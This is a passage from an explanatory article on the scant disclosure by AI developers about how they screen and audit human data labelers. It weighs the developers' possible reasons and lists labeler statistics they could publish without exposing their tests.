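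Contracts with data vendors could prevent disclosure, since vendors have their own methods to protect. But HelpSteer2 and BeaverTails both name their vendors and describe the vendors' checks, so at least some vendors allow disclosure. A developer can also publish the results of its own tests without describing the vendor's checks.

A developer may not know what its vendor is doing. In July 2025, Business Insider found a spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder belonging to the vendor Surge AI, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. It listed more than 120 websites that people working on Claude could use when writing prompts and answers, and more than 50 that they had to avoid. The banned sites included The New York Times, Stanford University and the scientific publisher Wiley, so the list may have affected which facts labelers could check.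 Anthropic said it did not know about the list. If so, it could not have disclosed the list or judged whether it made the labels worse. That is a reason for developers to audit their vendors more closely.

A third possible reason is that candidates could use published details to cheat. This is a good argument for keeping the questions and answers secret, but a weak one for hiding the pass mark. If each question on Meta's test of judgment had two possible answers, someone who knew the pass mark of 27 out of 31 but guessed every answer would have about a 1 in 59,000 chance of passing.

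Some statistics, such as the share of planted errors among DeepFact's hidden test claims, would help labelers cheat. A developer could publish them once it has finished the project and retired the test items.

Chalkidis offers three further explanations. Companies now concentrate on reasoning, images and agents, so their reports do too. They may have nothing new to say about human feedback. They also rely more on feedback and training data from AI, and Meta and Alibaba have acknowledged that models generate most of their training data.

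The first of these explains why developers write less about screening and checking labelers, but not why they write almost nothing. If OpenAI's procedure had not changed since InstructGPT, it could say so in one sentence. The procedure has probably changed, because InstructGPT's labelers skipped tasks that needed expertise they lacked, whereas OpenAI now uses experienced professionals.

The growth of AI feedback is a better explanation, since a company that buys fewer human labels has less to report. But OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed in September 2026 that people still do some of the labeling. The remaining human labels can matter more, because developers may use them to check the AI models that do the rest of the judging. Mei and colleagues examined papers on long AI-written text at one large conference. The share that had people and AI models judge the same qualities rose from 4%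 in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

If a developer chooses an AI judge only by how often it agrees with human labels, errors in those labels can lead the developer to pick the worse judge. A judge that has learned to repeat labelers' mistakes could agree with them more often than a perfect judge would.

Chalkidis also makes the more serious charge that developers' silence hides how much their products depend on human work. Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource much of the labeling to poorer countries, and Chalkidis found no acknowledgment of this in the developers' documents. The newer statements from OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge the workers, but don't say how many there are, where they live or how many hours they work. These omissions are consistent with the charge, but the companies may also have seen no reason to publish these details.

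### Facts that would not expose the tests

None of these reasons justifies withholding everything. A developer could publish the following without revealing a single test question:

- The number of people who applied, took each test, passed, and went on to label, and the share of labels that came from the ten busiest.
- The length and pass mark of each test, who wrote the answer key, and how often those people agreed before discussing their answers.
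- The agreement rate during the work, with the number of items, the treatment of ties, a chance-corrected measure, and how often labelers used each label.
- The share of gold items that labelers missed, with factual errors counted separately from differences of opinion.
- The share of labels that reviewers corrected or rejected, the number of labelers removed, and the number of removals later found to be mistaken.
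- The share of comparisons that came from paid labelers, specialists, ordinary users and AI models.
- The error rate that outside experts found in a random sample of the labels used for training.
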